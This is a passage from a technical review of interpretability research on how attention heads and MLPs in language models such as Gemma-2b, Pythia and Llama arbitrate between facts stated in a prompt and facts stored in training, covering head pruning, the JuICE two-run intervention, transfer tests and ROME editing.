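The method takes two runs per candidate head, plus the baseline runs. Gong and colleagues evaluated it by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. The score fell to 0.40 when they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the method was not merely finding heads that matter whenever the model is disturbed.

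Similar searches for backup heads would be useful in studies of knowledge conflicts. Researchers could remove the strongest memory heads, then retest any that had appeared unimportant. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about ordinary searches, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. However, such searches could still miss an inactive backup or a head near the cut-off.

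### Heads that change sides

A head can also raise the probability of the in-context answer on one kind of prompt and of the memorized answer on another. Li and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2b with capitals the model could recall. They removed one head at a time and measured the average change in each answer's probability when the question followed either a single false sentence or a coherent false paragraph. The table shows the four heads whose removal raised the in-context answer's probability most on the one-sentence prompts.

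| Head removed | One sentence: in-context | One sentence: stored | Paragraph: in-context | Paragraph: stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L8H0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| L15H6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| L9H3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| L13H5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

When the context is one false sentence, removing any of the four heads makes the stored answer less likely. Li and colleagues call them "context heads", a confusing name because removing them makes the in-context answer more likely. When the context is a paragraph, removing L9H3 or L13H5 instead makes the stored answer more likely, so an intervention tuned on single sentences would push the answer the wrong way.

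Removing whole blocks also had inconsistent effects. Only 6 of the model's 26 attention blocks and 1 of its 26 MLP blocks were ones whose removal raised the probability of the stored answer on all three kinds of prompt (no false statement, one false sentence and a false paragraph). Removing both blocks of a layer never raised it on all three. Removing almost any component made the stored answer less likely when the prompt had no false statement and more likely when it had a false paragraph.

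The result for paragraphs may partly reflect general damage to the model. The stored answer starts with a probability of only about 0.03 in that setting, so almost any disturbance that stops the model from repeating the paragraph could raise it. General damage can't fully explain the results for the heads, because removing L8H0 or L15H6 still helped the in-context answer. But Li and colleagues give no figures for random heads to compare with these four.

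The two kinds of prompt differ in more than coherence. In the one-sentence version, the false statement and the unfinished sentence after it both open with "The name of the capital city of France is". The paragraph version names Beijing several times and ends with a question and the beginning of an answer. These differences in length, repetition or format could have changed what a head did.

Removing a head measures its total effect, so the table doesn't establish that the heads' own outputs changed direction. L9H3 could write much the same vector on both prompts while later layers respond differently. Measuring its direct effect on each prompt would help decide between these explanations. The reversal is a problem for control under either one.

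### When more removals help less

Li and colleagues next removed several heads at once. To choose them, they ranked heads on a small sample of paragraph prompts by how much removing each one alone raised the probability of the stored answer. They then removed the top-ranked heads together on the remaining prompts.

| Heads removed | Probability of the stored answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Top 1 | 0.12 |
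| Top 3 | 0.24 |
| Top 10 | 0.14 |

Removing the first three heads added 0.21, but removing the next seven took away 0.10, even though removing each head alone had helped. Li and colleagues attribute this to changes in the input to later heads. Once the early removals have weakened copying, a later head that supported the false answer may begin to support the true one, so removing it does harm.

Two simpler explanations are possible. Some lower-ranked heads may have done well on the small sample by chance, and removing ten heads may just damage the model more than removing three. Kahardipraja and colleagues saw a similar decline in Gemma 2 9B when they removed more than 20 context heads, but their results don't distinguish between these explanations either.

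### JuICE

Li and colleagues' remedy is called JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice". It avoids heads that change sides, and it bases the intervention on what the chosen heads did before anything else in the model changed. To favour stored answers, it works as follows:

1. Take four example questions and write each one without a false statement, with a false sentence and with a false paragraph.
2. Strengthen and weaken each head by several factors, one head at a time, and add up the changes in the stored answer's probability.
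3. Drop any head whose total is negative for any of the three versions. Rank the others by their combined score and keep the top five for strengthening and the top five for weakening (ten of each in larger models).
4. Run the new prompt through the unaltered model and save the outputs of the chosen heads.
5. Run the prompt again, adding a scaled copy of each saved output to what the same head now produces.

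If h₁ is the saved output, h₂ is the output in the second run, and β is the strength of the edit, the result is

JuICE: h₂ + βh₁

single run: h₂ + βh₂ = (1 + β)h₂

The single-run version is ordinary rescaling with α = 1 + β, so β = −1 removes the head. Suppose that a late head lowers Warsaw's lead by 4 logits in the first run but raises it by 2 after the edits to earlier heads. Removing the head in a single run reduces its contribution to 0. With the same β, JuICE subtracts the head's first-run contribution from its new one, which gives 2 − (−4) = 6. This keeps the 2 logits of new support for Warsaw and adds 4 more. JuICE can therefore take a head's output well outside its usual range, as reversing the head's sign does.

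The next table shows the percentage of correct answers from Gemma-2b, averaged over six types of fact. Li and colleagues chose the heads using only facts about capitals. They tested Jin and colleagues' head-pruning method with selection samples of two sizes.

| Method | No false statement | One false sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Instruction to ignore the context | 78.1 | 29.6 | 10.5 |
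| Head pruning, 4 examples | 63.5 | 25.7 | 0.1 |
| Head pruning, 200 examples | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Single-run version | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |

With JuICE, the model answered almost as well after a false paragraph as it had with no false statement. The single-run version is the most informative comparison because it selects heads in the same way as JuICE and also tunes its scaling factors on validation data. The second run added 16 points for false sentences and 21 for paragraphs. Pruning is a weaker baseline because it can only set heads to zero, while the other two methods can also strengthen or reverse them.

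The advantage was smaller in some other models. In Llama-2-7B, JuICE barely beat pruning on single sentences (82.5% against 82.0%) but was far ahead on paragraphs (83.0% against 54.5%). In Olmo-7b, pruning was slightly better on single sentences, and using two runs improved on the single-run version by only 3 to 5 points.

JuICE can also steer models towards in-context answers. It raised Gemma-2b's average over five tests from 45.0% to 66.2%, compared with 60.0% for pruning and 52.4% for the single-run version. Four of those tests require unusual continuations, such as ending the saying "Better late than" with "early", so they have little to do with facts. On NQ-Swap, which uses passages with swapped names, context-aware decoding beat JuICE in three of the six models, scoring 37.0% against 13.0% in StableLM 2 1.6B.

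The second pass roughly doubles the computation for each prediction, and the saved outputs take up some memory. Li and colleagues describe the loss of speed as slight but say the method may not suit uses where efficiency matters most. The second pass is less worthwhile in some models, where the single-run version achieves much of the gain.

### One matrix for copying and recall

Li and colleagues also built a small transformer in which one head both copies and recalls. It has two layers with one attention head each, and no MLPs. It has to solve two tasks whose sequences end in the same trigger token, q:

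- In the recall task, a subject such as Poland appears among unrelated tokens, and the model must output the answer it has stored for that subject.
- In the copying task, q has appeared earlier, followed by some token, and the model must output that token again.

A conflict arises when a sequence contains both Poland and an earlier q followed by London.

The first head records at each position which token came before it, as in the usual induction mechanism. The second head attends to the position after the earlier q with a score of a_copy, and to the subject with a score of a_fact. Its value and output matrices combine to form

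W_O W_V = w_copy Σ_k u_k e_kᵀ + w_fact Σ_s u_answer(s) e_sᵀ

Here e is a token's input vector and u is its vector in the vocabulary matrix. The w_copy part links each ordinary token k to itself, which is copying. The w_fact part links each subject s to its stored answer. Both parts are in the same matrix, so scaling it strengthens or weakens both at once.

The softmax turns the attention scores into exponentials, so the model gives the stored answer when

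w_fact · exp(a_fact) > w_copy · exp(a_copy)

If a_copy is 3 and a_fact is 2, the stored link must be more than e ≈ 2.7 times as strong as the copying link for Warsaw to score higher than the copied answer. Yu and colleagues found that models more often recall facts that were frequent in training. Li and colleagues connect this finding with the strength requirement, since frequent facts could have larger values of w_fact or a_fact.

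The construction also shows how a head can switch from promoting one answer to promoting the other. The table applies these attention scores to a ten-token sequence, with w_copy and w_fact both set to 10.

| Intervention | London's logit | Warsaw's logit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 2.1 | London |
| Remove the first head | 0.6 | 4.5 | Warsaw |
| Remove both heads | 0 | 0 | No preference |
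| JuICE, subtracting both saved outputs | −5.1 | 2.4 | Warsaw |

Without the first head, the second can no longer locate the token after q, so it attends mostly to Poland and becomes a memory head, although its weights haven't changed. A search on the intact model might select both heads for removal, but removing both also destroys this recall. JuICE subtracts the output that the second head had in the first run (mostly London) and keeps its output in the second run (mostly Warsaw).

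Li and colleagues prove that JuICE gives the stored answer in an example where removing both heads fails. Removing only the first head also works in this example, and it takes a single run. The proof therefore shows that combining removals can fail, but not that a second run is necessary.

The model leaves out much of what makes real conflicts difficult. It has no MLPs to store facts and only one head in its second layer, so copying and recall have to share that head's matrix. A large model could use different heads for them. The model also has no backup heads and no final normalisation. Each subject is a single token that already includes the relation, as if "capital of Poland" were one word. The token to copy comes from a different part of the vocabulary from the stored answers, so if London is the token to copy, it cannot also be the stored capital of another country. Li and colleagues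 gave both tasks the same trigger token to make them collide.

They also prove that gradient descent can learn such a second layer, but the proof assumes that the first layer is already in place, that attention is simplified and has no softmax, and that all token vectors are perpendicular to one another. The theory shows that one head can hold both mechanisms and that training can produce such a head, but not that L9H3 or L13H5 in Gemma-2b works this way.

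## Whether the same heads work on other prompts, subjects and models

Two influential heads in Gemma-2b switched which answer they promoted when the false claim grew from one sentence to a paragraph. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites this result to argue that the findings of Yu and colleagues do not generalise well and that scaling a single head may not steer a model reliably. The conclusion is probably right, but heads in Gemma-2b are only indirect evidence about a head in Pythia-1.4b. Yu and colleagues had already tested their own heads on other facts, and the intervention failed.

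### From capitals to other facts

Yu and colleagues tested the two heads on COUNTERFACT, whose answers include names and dates as well as places. One prompt reads "Apple A5 is developed by Google. Apple A5 is created by". They kept the examples that the model completes correctly without the false statement, then scaled the memory head and the context head by the factors they had chosen for capitals. Stored answers and in-context answers both became less common, and other outputs became more common.

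They suggest that head 15.7 holds knowledge from only one field, since it mostly writes words connected with geography. That explains why reversing it wouldn't make the model copy "Google", but reversing a head with nothing to contribute shouldn't have changed the answers. The prompt format may be another reason. On World Capitals, reversing the head made most replies begin with words like "The capital of Poland is", after which the model copied the false city. A COUNTERFACT prompt stops mid-sentence, which leaves no room for such an opening. Asking about companies in the World Capitals format would separate the effect of the subject from that of the wording.

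Dotsinski and colleagues found that the effect of the two suppressing heads in GPT-2 small differed greatly between topics, although these heads should depend less on the subject because they make whatever word the model is about to copy less likely. When they multiplied the heads' attention to the false answer by 5, true answers outnumbered false ones only for vehicles, computers and electronics, and internet and telecoms. They also tried the 228 usable prompts from MQuAKE, a collection mostly about entertainment, sport, and law and government. The edit again worked best on computers and electronics, where true answers rose from two to eight out of nine. Results for most other topics barely changed, and false answers increased for people and society.

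Dotsinski and colleagues infer that different topics rely on different heads. A simpler explanation is that the model can copy the true answer from many product names. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* separates prompts where the subject allows such copying from the rest, and the edit works better on them. At α = 10, the model gives the true answer on 71% of these prompts, against 23% for other subjects.

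Even the 23% is an improvement, since the unaltered model gave only 412 true answers in total. If all of them had come from the 3,771 prompts without the answer in the subject, the starting share would have been 11%. The edit adds at least 12 percentage points on these prompts, where the model cannot copy the answer from the subject. In Pythia-6.9B, it raises the share on such prompts from roughly 30% to 40%. These gains are a better estimate of how much suppression helps recall than the headline figure of 50% true answers.

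### Heads that specialise in one kind of answer

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* also grouped the prompts by category and measured each head's direct effect in each group. In GPT-2 small, the heads' contributions changed far more with the answer's category than with the subject's, though each group in this comparison had only 124 prompts. The important heads varied in strength but always favoured the same answer.

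Heads in Pythia-6.9B were more specialised. The table shows which answer some of them favoured.

| Head | Organisations | Locations | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| L16H17 | In-context | Little effect | Little effect |
| L19H31 | Little effect | In-context | In-context |
| L21H7 | Stored | Little effect | Little effect |
| L20H18 | Little effect | Stored | Stored |
| L24H5 | Little effect | In-context | Stored |

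L18H10, which is not in the table, also favoured different answers in different categories. Its average effect on the difference between the two logits was 0.00 over the whole dataset, and L24H5's was 0.03, but L24H5 had a large effect on individual prompts (standard deviation 0.78). A search that ranks heads by average effect would discard both, because their contributions to different kinds of answer cancel out.

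L20H18 is one of the three heads that Ortu and colleagues strengthened in Pythia-6.9B, so their edit presumably helps less when the answer is a company. The paper did not scale heads separately for each category to test this. It suggests that heads become more specialised as models grow, but the evidence comes from two models that differ in much more than size.

### From one relation to another

Jin and colleagues concluded, more optimistically, that they had found universal memory and context heads. They chose the heads using only the capital-city relation, then removed the same heads on three other relations. They removed context heads to favour stored answers and memory heads to favour in-context answers. The table averages their results over eight models.

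| Relation | Stored answers, before and after | In-context answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 49.7% → 93.7% | 50.3% → 88.8% |
| Official language | 27.2% → 71.2% | 72.7% → 86.7% |
| Country of a city | 37.5% → 54.7% | 62.5% → 87.6% |
| Continent of a country | 28.4% → 54.9% | 71.5% → 79.5% |

Removing the context heads raised the share of stored answers by an average of 44 points for official languages, as much as for capitals, but by only 17 points for the country of a city. Results also varied widely between models. On continents, the share of stored answers rose from 30.9% to 90.5% in Llama 2 7B but only from 5.6% to 11.9% in Llama 2 13B. In Pythia-6.9B, the share for countries hardly changed (41.3% to 41.8%). In OPT-1.3B, removing the memory heads reduced the share of in-context answers about continents from 80.8% to 44.1%, and more than half of the outputs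 were then neither the stored nor the in-context answer.

"Universal" is too strong for these results, because all four relations concern geography. Head 15.7 in Pythia-1.4b, with its lists of countries and cities, might well have passed the same test. Jin and colleagues also removed dozens of heads at once. A group that large can cover several relations even if each head is narrow, so their results are compatible with the failure on COUNTERFACT.

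Li and colleagues tested the same method on facts outside geography. They again selected heads using capital cities, then gave the model one false sentence that named the wrong city for a company's headquarters and asked where the headquarters were. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The pruning column shows results for the 200-example version of the method.

| Model | No false statement | False sentence, no intervention | Head pruning | JuICE |
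|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 64.2 | 0.7 | 22.4 | 60.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 75.2 | 1.1 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3 | 1.4 | 55.3 | 75.9 |
| Olmo-7b | 73.6 | 21.1 | 64.1 | 65.5 |
| Phi-2 | 36.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 23.3 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 50.5 | 1.5 | 40.9 | 47.5 |

Li and colleagues write that heads chosen for capitals transfer to official languages but not to company headquarters. Their results support this for Gemma-2b and Phi-2, but not for Llama-2-7B, where pruning these heads restored nearly all the headquarters answers that the model gives without a false statement in the prompt. Gemma-2b is also a poor case for judging transfer, because pruning worked less well there even on capitals (15.1% to 64.3%) and did general damage, lowering accuracy on headquarters from 64.2% to 44.3% when the prompt had no false statement.

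A coherent false paragraph gives its claim more support than a short false statement does. After reading a false paragraph, the pruned Llama-3-8B answered 92.4% of prompts correctly on capitals and 84.0% on languages, but only 9.4% on headquarters and 4.9% on book authors. The pruned Llama-2-7B reached only 12.1% on headquarters but 70.9% on book authors. A head selection can therefore transfer well to a new relation when the false claim is short and fail when it is longer.

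JuICE transferred better, scoring 73.6% in Llama-2-7B and 74.8% in Llama-3-8B on headquarters questions that followed a false paragraph. Filtering out heads whose effect reverses between prompts probably helps. Li and colleagues used validation examples to tune both methods, setting the number of heads to prune and the strength of JuICE's edits. The results are therefore better evidence that the choice of heads transfers than that one fixed setting does.

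A false statement about Amazon's headquarters makes the model copy from the prompt and also contradicts what the model has learned, so heads involved in either process could affect the result. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) uses prompts without a contradiction. For example, a prompt mentions Japan's capital and then asks Llama 3.1 8B for China's, and the model may wrongly answer Tokyo. The paper zeroes sets of heads and tests how they transfer. It describes the true distractor as a weaker but cleaner attack than a false statement. Heads whose removal reduces this error in several relations would be better candidates for general copying heads than heads tested only on geographical conflicts.

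### Rewording the prompt

The heads in GPT-2 small keep their roles when only the prompt's opening changes. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* replaced "Redefine" with nine other openings, including "Repeat", "New fact" and "Pretend the following is true", and no important head switched between promoting the true answer and promoting the false one. The size of the effect still depends on the opening. The next table shows the share of all 6,098 prompts that produced true answers before and after Dotsinski and colleagues multiplied the two attention weights by 5.

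| Opening | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validate | 6.2% | 47.4% | 41.1 |
| Assess | 6.4% | 46.6% | 40.3 |
| Redefine | 5.0% | 44.6% | 39.7 |
| Verify | 4.2% | 40.8% | 36.5 |
| Review | 1.9% | 29.9% | 28.0 |
| Fact Check | 3.4% | 30.9% | 27.5 |

The edit helped least when the prompt opened with "Fact Check", which someone worried about false claims might choose. Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that these opening words encourage copying to different degrees. If so, the false answer may have a larger lead before the edit when the prompt opens with "Review" or "Fact Check", and the same edit would overturn it less often.

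Changing the sentences themselves matters more. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* applied the same edit to its nine combinations of sentence frames. Each cell gives the number of true answers out of 10,000, first for the unaltered model and then with the edit at α = 5.

| First sentence | Second: standard | Second: "Consider" | Second: "Many people know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 412 → 5,032 | 603 → 6,175 | 749 → 6,066 |
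| "Consider" | 2,186 → 7,651 | 45 → 2,896 | 259 → 5,636 |
| "Many people know" | 1,928 → 6,988 | 761 → 6,126 | 10 → 2,990 |

Strengthening the two heads helped in every case, but it gave the fewest true answers in the three cases where both sentences have the same frame, since repetition makes copying stronger. A factor of α = 10 worked better than 5 for repeated frames but worse for mixed ones. With a standard first sentence and a "Consider" second sentence, going from 5 to 10 reduced true answers from 6,175 to 3,924. A factor tuned on one wording can therefore be too strong for another. The new frames keep the same subjects, so in many of these prompts the model could still copy the true answer from a product's name.

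Turning the second sentence into a question had the largest effect. Without any intervention, GPT-2 small gave the true answer 49.8% of the time in this format, slightly more than the 44.6% it reached with the head edit in the original format, so rewording the prompt had about as much effect as changing the network. In Pythia-6.9B, the question format also reversed the order of the average logits, putting the true token above the false one.

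When Dotsinski and colleagues added the head edit to the question format, true answers rose by 14 percentage points, to 64% of all prompts, a much smaller gain than on the original prompts.

| Format | Change in false answers | Change in true answers | Outputs with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −2,617 | +2,418 | 199 |
| Question | −1,996 | +593 | 1,403 |

The edit removed many false answers in both formats. In the original format, true answers replaced almost all of them, but in the question format, other outputs replaced more than two-thirds. Perhaps the question had already elicited most of the true answers the model could easily produce, so on the remaining prompts the true answer was too weak to replace the false one. The result also fits the account of these heads as suppressors.

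Jin and colleagues also tested head removal on new wording. They had a language model rewrite each false statement about a capital as a short document, then removed the same context heads as before. The share of stored answers rose from 47.2% to 93.3% in GPT-2 XL and from 43.1% to 76.5% in GPT-J. For OPT-2.7B, their table shows stored answers falling from 46.6% to 2.8% and in-context answers rising to 87.6%, but it marks these as the best results for increasing stored answers, so the two columns are probably swapped.

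Li and colleagues tested JuICE on prompts with random openings such as "As we all know" or "According to the textbook". After a single false sentence, it produced 64.5% correct answers in Gemma-2b (75.3% with the usual wording), 75.7% in Llama-2-7B (82.5%) and 70.8% in Llama-3-8B (84.2%), averaged over six relations. Without an intervention, none of the models exceeded 4% on the reworded prompts, so JuICE kept most of its effect. Accuracy fell much more in some cases, such as company headquarters in Llama-3-8B, where it dropped from 75.9% to 47.7%.

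### Repeating the recipe in other models

Head numbers do not correspond across separately trained models, so head 15.7 of Pythia-1.4b has no counterpart at the same position in GPT-2 XL. Yu and colleagues had to search again in each model and chose memory head 17.17 in Pythia-2.8b and 35.19 in GPT-2 XL. Jin and colleagues say their method generalises across models in the sense that the same procedure finds useful heads in each one.

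Ortu and colleagues' procedure worked poorly in Llama 3.1 8B. Using direct logit attribution, Dotsinski and colleagues found one head, L27H20, that strongly favoured the false answer, while support for the true answer was spread over several heads. They set L27H20 to zero and, separately, strengthened the two heads that contributed most to the true answer, L28H15 and L31H14, with α = 5. Both edits had only a mild effect, raising the share of true answers from 15% to 22%.

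Dotsinski and colleagues offer two explanations. Llama may distribute the choice over more heads than GPT-2 small does, or their method may fail to find the heads that matter. The layer-by-layer results support the second explanation, since about half of the final logits for both answers appeared only in the last layer and almost nothing was visible in the first 15. They also cite evidence that reading intermediate vectors through the vocabulary matrix is unreliable in larger models. Direct logit attribution also misses any head that acts through later layers.

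Three later experiments had more success in the same model or a closely related one. Kahardipraja and colleagues removed 60 context heads chosen by relevance propagation, which restored recall of stored answers to about two-thirds of its level without a passage. Zeng and colleagues chose heads for each prompt by direct logit attribution and largely controlled which instruction the model obeyed, though changing a random half of the heads also had a large effect. Li and colleagues used JuICE to edit up to 20 heads in Llama-3-8B, which raised average accuracy after one false sentence from 11.0% to 84.2%.

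Zeng and colleagues' result shows that direct logit attribution can find useful heads in this model, at least when both instructions are in the prompt. The other two results show that a small fraction of Llama's 1,024 heads can have a large effect on factual answers. Together, the results suggest that control is spread over more than one or two heads, but not over most of the network. They do not rule out that Dotsinski and colleagues also picked the wrong heads, since each experiment used different prompts and a different edit. A fairer comparison would be to remove the relevance-selected heads on Dotsinski and colleagues' 13,120 Llama prompts.

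The choice of edit may also have contributed. In GPT-2 small, strengthening the chosen heads' attention to the false answer works because those heads suppress what they attend to. If L28H15 and L31H14 instead use information from the subject to raise the true answer, multiplying their attention to the false answer would help little.

Interventions on heads have also affected newer models. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) used artificial biographies to test JuICE on conflicts between two answers that a model had learned in training. With 30 heads selected for each answer, the success rate ranged from 83.9% in Qwen3-4B to 99.4% in OPT-2.7B. Since neither answer comes from the prompt, this shows that the method transfers to another kind of conflict, but not that heads chosen for copying would have the same effect there.

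The largest model in these transfer tests is Llama 2 13B, released in 2023, and the newest are from the Qwen3 family, released in 2025. Among these models, size does not predict success well. When Jin and colleagues removed context heads, OPT-1.3B and Pythia-12B both gave the stored answer on 95.0% of prompts about capitals, but Llama 2 13B did so on 86.3%.

### From one generated token to the next

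Many of these experiments score a single token, but answers often span several, and the heads that copy the first may not copy the next. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, studied this in five models. They hid a sentence such as "The magic word is [long random string]" in a distracting document and asked for the magic word. At each step, they counted a head as a retrieval head if the token it attended to most was in the hidden sentence and matched the token the model was about to write.

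In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads met this definition at an average step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads met it at least once. To compare consecutive steps, Lin and colleagues used the Jaccard similarity:

similarity = heads active at both steps / heads active at either step

The average similarity between the sets of heads active at two steps was 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and up to 0.51 in the other models. If two steps each had 13 active heads, a similarity of 0.28 would mean they shared only about six.

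They then masked the active heads at each step and had the model generate the token again. This harmed retrieval far more than masking random heads or the same average number of heads from a fixed list of the strongest. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, they masked more and more of the active heads. Several heads from the fixed list took over, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time they had masked 20.

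The definition of an active head may partly explain this turnover. A head that gives the right token its second-highest attention weight counts as inactive, so a small shift in attention can remove it from the list. The masking test also favours the changing set, because the researchers choose that set after seeing which token the model is about to write, information they don't use for a fixed list. Random strings are also unusual text, and the model has no stored answer that competes with them.

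The results still raise a problem for interventions that use the same heads throughout an answer. If a false city's name spans several tokens, removing the heads that copy the first token may be enough to prevent the model from starting the name. To make the model copy the whole name correctly, an intervention would have to work at every token, and the useful heads may differ from one token to the next.

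A small network can predict the useful heads in advance to some extent. Lin and colleagues trained one to do this from the model's final hidden state, then used five predicted heads at each step to decide which parts of a text the model could read. They measured word overlap with the correct answer on questions that require combining several facts. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.559 with the predicted heads and 0.510 with five fixed ones. The difference was only 0.005 in Llama 2 13B, and Llama 3.2 3B did better with the fixed heads, scoring 0.539 against 0.499.

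## Whether controlling the answer shows where the fact is stored

Reversing head 15.7 makes Pythia-1.4b repeat a false capital on most World Capitals prompts, but this doesn't show that the head stores the true capitals. Papers on factual recall often fail to distinguish between four claims about a component, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What supports it | What could mislead |
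|---|---|---|
| The component affects the answer | Changing it shifts the answers' scores more than changing random components does | The shift may be too small to matter |
| The answer needs it | Removing it, or giving it its activation from another prompt, changes the answer | The component may only help the model read the question, and backups can hide a real need |
| It is enough to change the answer | Strengthening it, reversing it or inserting a saved activation changes the answer | The edit may override the usual mechanism from outside |
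| It stores the fact | Its weights link the subject to the answer, and changing those weights changes this fact and little else | An edit can insert a new fact in a place that never held the old one |

The heads in earlier sections show that one of these claims can be true without the others. Strengthening L10H7 and L11H10 often changes GPT-2 small's answer, but the unaltered model seldom depends on them, and they can act as copy suppressors without storing anything about the iPhone. Llama 3.1 8B depends on the universal head L1H29 for many unrelated tasks, so that head is unlikely to store particular facts. A head could also store a fact but fail the tests of need and sufficiency, if a backup replaces it when it is removed and other heads outweigh it when it is strengthened.

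### Rank-one editing

To test storage more directly, a researcher can change the weights. Meng and colleagues did this after their causal tracing had pointed to middle-layer MLPs. Their method is called ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing, and it treats part of an MLP as a lookup table. An MLP block first turns the residual stream into a long vector k, the key. A second matrix, W, then turns the key into the block's output, v = Wk. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes three steps:

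1. Record the key at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over about 50 random openings. Call it k\*.
2. Search for an output v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that it turns k\* into v\*.

The last step has an exact solution:

new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C records how keys vary in Wikipedia text. The added matrix is one column times one row, which is what "rank one" means. For any other subject with key k, the block's output changes by

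(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The fraction is 1 for the Space Needle and close to 0 for a subject with an unrelated key. If it is 0.1 for another tower, that tower receives a tenth of the change.

On 7,500 COUNTERFACT records, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the original on 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that should have been unaffected, it gave the right answer a higher probability than the new one 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and those in the middle layers carried over best to paraphrases, with a peak at layer 18. Meng and colleagues took this agreement with causal tracing as confirmation that the middle-layer MLPs store the facts.

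### Whether tracing predicts where edits work

The agreement was between averages over many facts. If an edit works by overwriting the place that holds a fact, it should also work best on the particular facts that tracing finds at the edited layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 COUNTERFACT facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They traced each fact through the model's MLP layers, edited it with ROME at nine different layers, and scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in probability it achieved:

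rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

where P is the probability of the new answer. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the average score was 99%. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at that layer and its rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

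Those two percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The 94.7% may mostly reflect ROME's failure at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues found similar results when they scored paraphrases and similar subjects, and when they used other editing methods that left more variation.

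They also tried tasks in which the location of the old fact ought to matter more than it does for inserting a new one. In one they erased the true answer, in another they made it more probable, and in a third they trained the model to give it even when noise hid the subject. The third task imitates causal tracing most closely. Across all tasks and methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average, and the tracing results explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most on the noise task, which has little practical use, and hardly helped even with erasing facts.

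Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer can outweigh what five or ten others contributed. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact, which makes the result less surprising. But that conjecture doesn't explain why ROME also worked outside the middle layers, at layers 1 and 25 of GPT-J's 28.

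A successful edit shows that changing certain weights can change the model's output. Those weights need not be in the same place as the activations that causal tracing identifies as carrying information about the fact. The edit is therefore weak evidence about where the fact was originally stored, but this does not invalidate causal tracing.

The experiments covered MLP layers in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, not attention heads, but the same caution applies to heads. Yu and colleagues chose the final heads by testing the intervention itself. This is a good way to find heads that control the answer, but it doesn't show whether a head stored the fact or only outweighed the components that did.

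### Recall as a sum of partial contributions

Ordinary recall also seems to depend on adding contributions together. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8b. None contained a false statement. They used direct logit attribution and split each head's contribution by the words it read from. If the subject contributed more than ten times as much as the relation, they called the head a subject head, and if the reverse was true, a relation head. They found four kinds of contribution at the last position:

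- Subject heads read from "Colosseum" and raise words connected with it, such as Italy and Rome. They do this whatever the question is. A prompt that asks for Michael Jordan's country still raises "basketball".
- Relation heads read from "country of" and raise many countries, with almost no regard for the subject.
- Mixed heads read from both.
- MLPs raise many countries too, without favouring the right one.

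The sum can be right even when every part is wrong, as in this invented example.

| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | +3 | +4 | 0 |
| Relation head | +3 | 0 | +4 |
| Sum | +6 | +4 | +4 |

The subject head alone would produce Rome and the relation head alone would produce Spain, but together they produce Italy. The model's actual output is similar, with Italy ranked first, Albania second and Rome third.

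In the invented example, removing the relation head changes the answer to Rome. The original answer therefore depends on a head that holds no information about the Colosseum. Even the subject head holds only part of the fact, because it reads a vector to which earlier MLPs have already added information. The smallest part of the model that stores the fact may therefore be a chain of several components.

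Chughtai and colleagues give better evidence for the different kinds of head than for how much each kind matters, which they did not measure. They found the same kinds in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. However, they describe the boundary of the mixed group as fuzzy, and their early results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

Their results also show that conflict tests can miss relation heads. Warsaw and London are both capitals, so a relation head that raises the logits of all capitals equally doesn't change the difference between these two. A search based on that difference would miss the head, even though removing it might stop the model from naming capitals at all. Splitting head 15.7's contribution by source word would help show whether it retrieves Warsaw from "Poland" or raises place names in general.

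The additive account also suggests how ROME could succeed without changing the old association. If the edit adds enough to the new answer's score, it can outweigh every other contribution. Chughtai and colleagues cite a 2022 investigation by Thibodeau which suggests that ROME may only insert a "loud" fact of this kind.

### Two contradictory facts in the same weights

A model can also learn both answers in training, so that neither has to come from the prompt. *Where Knowledge Collides* creates this situation with 2,000 fictional people, half of whom have a second biography that contradicts the first on one point. Niels Cavalli, for instance, attends the University of Ukopnwm in one and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. The paper trained four models on all the biographies, and a second version of each model without the contradicting biographies.

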